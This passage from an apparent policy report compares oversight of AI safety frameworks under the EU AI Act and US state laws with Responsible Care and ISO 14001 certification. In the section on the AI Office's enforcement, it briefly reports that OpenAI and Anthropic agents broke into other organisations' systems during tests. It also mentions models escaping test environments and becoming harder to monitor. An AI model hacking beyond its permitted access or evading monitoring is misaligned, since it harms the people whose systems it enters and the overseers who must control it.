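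The framework must also describe who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The report includes a detailed checklist, so the AI Office could ask every signatory the same questions. It could ask xAI, for example, who decides on a release, which the company's published framework leaves out.

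The public may see little of these frameworks. Signatories of the Code send the full framework to the AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code could therefore make companies more accountable to the regulator without making them easier for outsiders to compare.

### Who signed and who held back

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and many smaller firms to which the safety chapter probably doesn't apply.

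Seven of the twelve companies that had published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025 are on the list, if xAI counts. The other five (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia) are not, nor are any of the Chinese developers that signed at Seoul.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. More than a year later it still had not signed the other two chapters. The Commission expects it to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means".

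Meta declined to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A code that explains how to comply with a short legal duty will be more detailed than the duty itself, so extra detail alone doesn't show that the Code goes beyond the Act. But a company could reasonably fear that the AI Office would come to treat the Code as the only acceptable way to comply. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. It has since expanded its own framework, which it could use to help show that it complies with the Act, though the Office doesn't have to accept it.

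Mistral signed the whole Code but had published no safety framework by June 2026, and it was still listed as a signatory that September. This does not prove that it has broken the Code, since it might have given the AI Office an unpublished framework or might argue that the safety chapter doesn't apply to its models. Neither explanation would excuse it from its promise at Seoul to publish a framework.

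### What the AI Office has checked so far

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. During that first year, the Office relied on informal "technical compliance dialogues". Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

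The Office also has new sources of information and advice. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers, another for companies that build products on another company's model, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. An employee who knows that a company is ignoring its framework can now take the evidence to the Office, which has the power to act on it.

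The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

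Accounts also differ on how many companies received the requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports more than thirty in total, while Mondaq gives that number for the training-data questions alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. The Chinese companies had not signed the Code, so the Commission has already applied the law to developers outside the voluntary scheme.

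The requests came with guidance on how companies should carry out outside evaluations, which may help make those evaluations comparable. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, writes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". They are the mildest formal step the Office can take, although a company that answers misleadingly risks a fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic received particular attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered the documents insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays Euronews' findings in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without having verified them.

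On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen's explanation to journalists in Lisbon shows how much the Office still depends on the companies. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that both had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Even an honest company may therefore fail to report an incident because it hasn't noticed it.

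It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the European market. If the specialists are right, the Office will have little power over one of the most dangerous stages of development. A company's own framework might cover that stage, since several apply during training or internal use.

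By mid-October the Office had not found a breach or imposed a penalty, and in November it was still gathering information. It has had these powers for only a few months, so its record is weak evidence of how strict it will be. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in the first months will influence whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a gesture.

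The AI Office comes closer to central verification than any other body that oversees AI frameworks, but so far it has mostly read what companies send it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is already building secure environments where it can test models itself. Those tests would give it evidence that does not come from developers.

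### What the American states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers that pass the computing threshold but have less revenue have lighter duties.

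A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also cover who inside the company makes sure that staff follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

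Nobody routinely checks whether the company does what it has written. It publishes a report with each new frontier model and sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. It has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would usually learn of one only through a whistleblower, an incident or a careful reader.

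New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. It also covers developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million, and requires them to publish a framework and follow it. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Unlike California, New York creates an office within its financial regulator to oversee the developers and issue public reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

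Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A yearly audit can find a breach before it causes an accident, whereas incident reporting usually finds one afterwards.

| Law | Main duties apply to | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The AI Office, with outside evaluators of the company's choosing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
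| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No routine check; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A new state office; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | – |

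Two California bills deal with the people who check AI developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private organisations to assess developers. Any developer could apply for certification, and certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would make certification far more valuable than an ordinary badge. But the approved organisations would compete for developers' business, which could tempt them to be lenient. To guard against this, the bill would let the attorney general withdraw approval from an organisation that lost its independence.

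AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The bill would not require developers to hire an auditor, so it matters most alongside a law that does. SB 53 does not require audits either. An earlier draft called for them yearly from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote.

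### Whether the laws reward vague promises

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to write one vague enough to be hard to break. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, and another promises "appropriate external input". Both then release a model after one week of outside testing. The first has broken its framework and could owe California up to $1 million, while the second probably owes nothing.

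An early dispute under SB 53 concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. That may well be what OpenAI meant, but the ambiguity helped its defence, and other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that unclear wording can be useful.

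SB 53's fines seem too small to make a company rewrite its whole framework in more cautious language. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with the full duties, and a far smaller share for Google or Meta. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more, but they already gave companies a reason to word their frameworks cautiously before SB 53.

The timing of the known changes is also evidence against the law being their cause. SaferAI found most frameworks vague before SB 53 applied, and xAI had already softened its promises by then. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment the month after the law took effect, but the reasons it gave were about competitors. These laws plausibly give companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, and one dispute is suggestive, but there is no good evidence yet that the laws have had this effect.

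The laws also set minimum contents for frameworks, so a large developer in California, for example, can't leave out thresholds or internal use. It can still write about them loosely, because SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach but sets no thresholds. Anthropic's compliance framework now defines a catastrophe more precisely, using the figures in the California law.

California's SB 53 also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Edits without a clear justification, like those Google DeepMind and xAI made in 2025, could now break the law. A company may still lower its standards if it explains why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so even a company with a vague framework may not exaggerate how well it is managing those risks.

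The European approach deals with vagueness more directly. The Code calls for measurable tiers and a justification of each decision, and the AI Office can find a framework inadequate even if the company has followed it fully. A company would therefore gain little by weakening its promises, if the Office has the staff and the will to object. The Office can apply the same test to companies that have not signed the Code, because the underlying duty is to assess and reduce the risk.

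If auditors in Illinois are allowed to report that a promise is too vague to test, companies will have a reason to be specific. Audits that check only for compliance would give an advantage to companies that write vague promises.

### Whether voluntary frameworks prepare for law or delay it

Supporters of voluntary frameworks see them as a trial run for regulation. Companies try out different methods, and legislators can then require the ones that seem to work. SB 53 fits this account well. Newsom signed it two years after Anthropic published the first framework, and the contents it requires closely resemble what the leading companies had already written. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. In China, industry pledges had earlier become the basis for rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

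Existing frameworks also make a law easier to obey, because a company without one would have to start from nothing. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that just before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety and security work matched the Code.

Critics answer that governments and companies have repeatedly offered voluntary schemes in place of law. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for developers of general-purpose models, with no penalties at first. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The latest example is the White House Accord, which Euronews contrasted with the EU's approach in *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI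 pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

The first two attempts did not stop the laws. The European Parliament resisted the three governments, and the final Act imposes binding duties supplemented by a voluntary code. California passed SB 53 without the exemption OpenAI wanted. So far, a voluntary arrangement has taken the place of a law only at the US federal level. The Trump administration opposed broad AI legislation before the Accord existed, so the Accord may be more a result of that opposition than a cause of the delay.

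Critics have a better case on the content of the laws, because California and New York ended up requiring mostly what the leading companies were already doing. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has neither requirement. New York's legislature also passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk, but the final RAISE Act follows California's approach and omits the ban.

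The voluntary frameworks were not necessarily the reason Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, and many companies and investors had lobbied against it. But the frameworks did give legislators a milder option that the industry could hardly call impossible. For companies that already had frameworks, the new laws changed the penalty for breaking promises more than the promises they had to make. The laws require much more of large developers that had published nothing.

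## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI safety frameworks are too new to show how companies behave when their promises go unchecked for many years. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is much older, and American companies ran it for more than a decade without outside checks. During that time, a public register recorded what plants released, so researchers could compare members with companies that had not joined.

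### From Canada to the American trade association

The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association started Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. According to *Voluntary Codes*, a book on private governance, the association called the programme "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", though the programme also contained detailed codes of practice.

American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster. On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in the Indian city and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people (Barnett and King, 2008, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). The public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies (King and Lenox, 2000,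 *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most US chemicals. Britain's association adopted the guidelines the same year and later made them compulsory for its members, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). In many other countries, a company could belong to the national association without joining the programme.

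### Codes without inspectors

The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employ
 health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means looking after a chemical once it has left the plant.

The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set results for them to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process, giving up a solvent, or using less paper in its offices.

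Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. Outside verification was not required. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote their study.

Imposing penalties carried an antitrust risk, and it would also have required the chemical executives on the association's board to punish their peers. The board relied instead on embarrassment, an approach one member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". At the association's meetings, companies that had made progress could identify those that had not and press them to improve.

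*Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care. The American nuclear industry had a stronger scheme because a regulator backed it. The industry's self-regulatory body twice gave the government its assessment of a plant, and the government carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

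### How one company's accident harms the rest

Barnett and King argue that rival companies agree to a common code because an accident at any one of them can damage the reputation they all share. An insurance broker of the time said that underwriters became reluctant after Bhopal to cover any business that handled chemicals, including those that posed no danger to the public.

To test this, Barnett and King looked at share prices after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed someone. For each of 735 companies with chemical operations, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the five days after another company's accident. For example, if a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but this time rises only 0.2%, its return is 1 percentage point lower than investors would have expected.

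Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after it started. Barnett and King tested whether losses fell because people were forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant effect of time.

The improvement came because accidents at members' plants now did less harm to everyone else. Members were no better protected than non-members when another company had an accident, so a company could free-ride by staying out of the programme.

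Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and a safety measure costs one of them $3 million but prevents $10 million in reputational damage across the industry. The company's share of that saving is only $1 million, so it has no reason to pay. A company that made up 40% of the industry would save $4 million and would pay even if nobody else did. King and Lenox use this reasoning to explain why a very large company such as DuPont would join regardless of what smaller companies did. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which follows the industry over ten years, also finds evidence that companies took part to sustain a programme that benefited the whole industry, rather than to gain a benefit reserved for members.

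Share prices reflect what investors expected, however, and do not measure whether plants became safer or cleaner. Barnett and King suspect that the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and helped companies respond quickly after an accident. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach directly, but if they are right, the programme could have repaired the industry's reputation without changing how much its members polluted.

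### Whether members cleaned up faster

To test the programme's effect on pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that the US Environmental Protection Agency has kept since 1987. A plant with at least ten employees must report its releases if, in a year, it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The register therefore covered both members and non-members, starting three years before the programme took effect.

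The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, and they owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted pollution from each of 246 chemicals according to the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic substance such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

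They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. This kept large plants from scoring badly merely because of their size, and meant that paint factories were not compared directly with makers of industrial gases.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that stayed out, as the shared-reputation theory predicts. They also operated in more polluting branches of the industry, and their plants polluted more than similar plants in the same branch. This fits adverse selection, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier companies rushed to join in later years or that cleaner ones left.

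After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. The yearly gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. It was statistically significant in the main analysis, but not when King and Lenox used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time. That model can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

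King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so members could truthfully report progress. But company-level estimates showed that the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members after 1990, compared with about 2 points for members. This difference remained statistically significant with fixed effects.

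King and Lenox looked for a benefit from joining in several ways and did not find one, but their study does not prove that joining made companies worse. Members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start. The models also explain only a small part of why emissions changed, since a plant's pollution may barely move for years and then drop when it installs new equipment. King and Lenox argue that a scheme like this probably needs penalties, administered by outsiders who know enough to judge each company.

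### Correcting for who joins

Companies choose whether to join, so it is difficult to compare members with non-members. The programme will look worse than it is if companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help or deflect criticism, and better than it is if companies that would have cut pollution anyway join for the credit.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for not dealing with this adequately. They also distrust one of the sources King and Lenox used for plant size, the yearly change in production that plants report themselves. A plant whose output fell by a fifth should report 0.8, but might report 8 or 80.

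They look for influences on a company's decision to join that don't directly affect pollution at the plant they are studying, which economists call instrumental variables. For example, if local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. Dow is then more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Nothing else has changed at the Louisiana plant, so if its pollution then differs from that of similar plants, the programme is a more plausible cause.

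This approach works only for companies with several plants. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other influences, including whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began, when membership carried no environmental duties.

An early draft of their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Before the correction, members' plants appeared to pollute about 20% more per employee than comparable plants. The correction reduced the difference to between 3% and 5%, which was no longer statistically significant, so most of the gap came from the kind of company that joined. The draft's margin of error ran from a 2% reduction in pollution to a 12% increase, so a large benefit is unlikely.

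The version published in 2013 reports worse results. It covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution per employee was 15.1% higher. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated effect of joining would offset almost four years of that decline.

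Members may have relaxed their efforts after joining. But the estimate changed from no clear effect to 15.9% between the two versions, which shows that its size depends on the sample and the model. The method also assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it clean up another. That is questionable, although the draft's statistical tests gave no reason to reject the instrumental variables. Neither version found that the programme made the average member cleaner.

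### What emissions data miss

Defenders of Responsible Care say that companies learned from one another and that the benefits reached companies outside the programme. The codes required members to audit their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. If non-members improved because of this help, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect. King and Lenox's finding that non-members began improving faster after 1990 is consistent with such an effect on non-members.

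It is also consistent with other explanations, such as campaigners turning their attention to non-members. If shared learning were the cause, it would be unclear why outsiders benefited more than the members who attended the workshops. King and Lenox cite a study of 16 plants which found that Responsible Care mostly influenced companies that already had an environmental programme, so it may have taught the least to those that most needed to learn.

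Responsible Care's defenders have better evidence on safety. Bhopal was an accident, and the emissions register is a poor measure of how well a company prevents explosions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, using official records of accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

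Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 for non-members, but they also ran larger and more hazardous plants. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrumental variable, based on how much each company releases of the air pollutants covered by strict federal rules. Companies that release a lot of these pollutants have to cut them anyway, so joining costs them little extra. The rules should have no direct effect on accidents, since a chimney filter doesn't stop a worker from falling or a tank from bursting.

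The next table gives their estimates for members' plants, from the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Accidents related to the codes or to process safety | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

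The evidence is weak for a 69% fall in serious accidents, which would be a remarkable success for a programme without inspectors. The first two differences are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply, and the difference in fatal accidents is not significant. The figures also conflict. Accidents related to the codes are a subset of all serious accidents, but the estimate for the subset is 6.70 and the estimate for the total in the same scenario is only 4.31.

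A second method pairs each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme. It gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that even this smaller reduction saved $180 million a year. But pairing accounts only for differences that the researchers could observe.

They also give a good reason why the same programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Accidents cost a company money in damage, lawsuits and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply by paying attention. The programme required chief executives to sign a yearly safety report and answer to their peers at regional meetings, and it required plants to audit themselves. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals on the register, a company could save money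 by doing nothing.

The safety evidence therefore weakens part of the case against Responsible Care. It suggests that a code without outside checks can work where companies already have a strong interest in the result and mainly need reminding. It doesn't support the programme's claim to have reduced pollution, which members had also promised to do.

### Adding outside certification

The criticism seems to have affected the programme. Barnett and King write that its leadership changed partly because of articles suggesting that it had not reduced pollution, and that the association reportedly disciplined some members for lax behaviour. King writes for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

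By 2002 the industry could reply that it had already replaced the rules Lenox was criticising. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes, along with a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification.

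The studies of pollution and accidents described above use data that end in 1996 or 2001, so they can't show whether certification helped. The programme's poor record on pollution without certification isn't enough to conclude that certification improved it.

Later researchers have treated the new rule as a natural experiment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compare emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* makes a similar comparison of accidents at 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010.

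If members' emissions fell by 20% after certification began and non-members' fell by 15% over the same years, comparing the two groups would attribute only the extra five percentage points to certification. The comparison assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without certification. Even then, it can't easily separate the effect of certification from the effects of the new management system and tougher leadership, which arrived within a few years of it.

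The value of certification also depends on what certifiers check. If they check only for procedures, which were all the original codes required, a plant with excellent paperwork could pass while its emissions rose.

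## ISO 14001 and auditors hired by the companies they audit

Companies have been able to get outside certification under ISO 14001 since 1996, nine years before the American chemical industry began to require it. To be certified, a company must run an environmental management system, a set of routines for finding out what harm a site does, deciding what to do about it, and checking that staff do it. The standard sets no limit on pollution, so two factories can hold the same certificate even if one pollutes ten times as much as the other. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) contrasts the standard's goal of "continual improvement" with the fixed discharge limits that regulators use.

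The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes ISO 14001 but does not issue certificates. Competing private certifiers audit companies against the standard and certify them, and each company chooses and pays its own certifier. BSI, Bureau Veritas and DNV all advertise on the page where ISO sells the standard. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check that the certifiers are competent, but no single body inspects all the companies.

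ISO published a new edition of ISO 14001 on 15 April 2026. According to DNV's *ISO 14001 revision*, the drafters tried to clarify existing requirements and add few new ones, so older research on the standard still applies.

### One factory's certificate

Suppose a factory makes brake parts, and its largest customer will buy only from certified suppliers, as Ford has required of its own suppliers. The factory first reviews its effects on the environment and the laws that apply to it. It finds that its main problems are solvent fumes and oily waste water. Managers write an environmental policy, set a target of cutting solvent use by 5% in two years, put someone in charge, train the staff, and write procedures for spills. The factory then audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

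Next, the factory asks several certifiers for quotes and hires one. The auditor reads the documents to see whether the factory is ready, then visits to interview staff and inspect records. If the auditor finds a fault, such as a night shift that hasn't been trained to deal with spills, the factory must correct it or, if the fault is minor, produce an acceptable plan to do so. The factory then receives a certificate that normally lasts three years. The certifier returns about once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carries out a full audit before renewing the certificate.

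Suppose solvent use rises by 10% because the factory has won more orders. The factory can keep its certificate if it has measured the increase, looked into the cause and revised its plan. It could lose the certificate for failing to keep records, even if its solvent use had fallen. Potoski and Prakash point out that a certified plant must commit to obeying environmental law but doesn't have to show that its compliance has improved.

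Setting up an ISO 14001 system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site around 2000. The standard lets a company avoid some of this expense by declaring its own compliance without an outside audit, although ISO encourages certification. Either way, the company must meet every requirement to claim conformity, according to ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition.

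### Where the certificates are

About 36,000 sites had ISO 14001 certificates in 2001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 676,232 certificates covering 1,176,389 sites. China had 381,019 of the certificates, or 56%.

The spread was already uneven when IEMA (2017), a British professional body for environmental managers, listed the ten countries with the most certificates. China had 137,230, Japan 27,372 and Italy 26,655. The United States came tenth with 5,582, behind Romania with 6,075, although the US economy is far larger.

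Small changes in these figures mean little. ISO attributed a 12% rise in 2020 mainly to China and warned that the numbers for individual countries fluctuate. ISO used to ask certifiers for their totals but now takes the data from a global database where accredited certifiers upload their certificates.

In a 2004 study of 142 countries, Eric Neumayer and Richard Perkins tested explanations for the standard's uneven spread. Countries that exported more to Europe and Japan, where many buyers wanted certified suppliers, had more certificates per person. So did countries with more foreign investment, since multinational companies can bring the standard with them or demand it from local suppliers. Richer countries and those with stronger pressure from civil society also had more.

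Charles Corbett and David Kirsch found in 2001 that ISO 14001 had also spread further in countries with many certificates for ISO 9000, the older family of quality management standards. A factory with a quality system already has document controls and internal audits, and probably a certifier it knows. China now has the most certificates for both, including 44% of the world's ISO 9001 certificates according to GlobalSTD, although its huge manufacturing sector would explain much of that anyway.

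American managers had a possible reason not to seek certification, because an audit might uncover violations that regulators could punish. About half the states protect companies that find and disclose their own violations. But Potoski and Prakash found no clear sign that plants in those states were more likely to seek certification. Plants were more likely to seek it if regulators inspected them more often, if they were larger, or if their neighbours were better educated.

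### What a certificate tells a distant buyer

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, explain that companies seek certification to show buyers what the buyers cannot see for themselves. A company can run a good environmental management system without telling anyone, but certification is public. Certification should be most useful to suppliers whose customers are far away or abroad, since those customers know little about the supplier and would find visiting expensive. The link between certificates and exports fits this account.

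King and colleagues also expected certification to matter more in long-term relationships. A buyer tied to one supplier can't easily leave if the supplier becomes careless, and the supplier's failures may damage the buyer's reputation. Their example from quality management is Ford, which couldn't see whether its tyre supplier, Bridgestone-Firestone, was keeping production under control. Quality checks broke down during a strike at one plant, and the faulty tyres caused severe losses at both companies.

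A certificate could show a buyer that the supplier has a working system, is improving, or is already cleaner than its competitors. It can show the last only if certification is easier for clean plants than for dirty ones. A college degree can identify able workers in the same way, even if college teaches them nothing useful, provided less able people find it too hard to finish. But much of the work of ISO 14001 is paperwork, which a dirty plant with a good administrator might manage easily.

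King and colleagues separated the effect of having an environmental management system from the effect of certifying it, and found that certification added little to environmental performance. The certificate may still be useful to buyers, because it shows that a plant has a system they could not otherwise see. It is much weaker evidence that the certifier's visits made the plant cleaner.

### Whether certified plants behave better

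Potoski and Prakash report a more favourable result. They studied 3,709 American plants regulated as major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent officially in breach of clean air rules. After allowing for each plant's earlier record, its size, how often regulators inspected it and its state's policies, they estimated that certification reduced the time spent in breach by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

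The averages are much closer together, with certified plants in breach 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%. The larger estimate comes from a model that corrects for the kind of plant that seeks certification. It implies that certified plants would have been in breach about 19% of the time without certification. That is possible, since plants with middling records were the most likely to join. The benefit also appeared in simpler models, but its size probably depends a good deal on the correction.

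To make this correction, Potoski and Prakash used a plant's past emissions to help predict whether it would join. The correction depends on their assumption that past emissions had no other effect on compliance. They justified this by noting that American clean air rules mostly specify equipment and reporting procedures, and seldom limit how much a plant may emit.

If that is right, a plant could improve its compliance record without polluting less. It might file reports on time and maintain its filters as its permit requires, while its chimneys emit as much as before. A management system ought to be good at these tasks. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the system's routines deal with violations caused by ignorance, while the outside audit discourages deliberate ones, but they had no direct evidence for either mechanism.

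Prakash and Potoski later reported in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that certified plants also pollute less on average. Other researchers disagree, partly because they make different comparisons. Comparing certified plants with all other plants attributes the effect of the whole management system to certification, while comparing them with plants that have uncertified systems measures only what certification adds. Even among studies of the second kind, Russo in 2002 and Melnyk and colleagues in 2003 found a clear extra benefit from certification, while several others agreed with King and colleagues that it was small.

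### Certified plants that ignore the standard

An average can also hide large differences between certified plants. Yin and Schmeidler surveyed all the American certificate holders for *Why do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* and found that they put the standard into practice in very different ways. These differences affected how the standard related to environmental performance.

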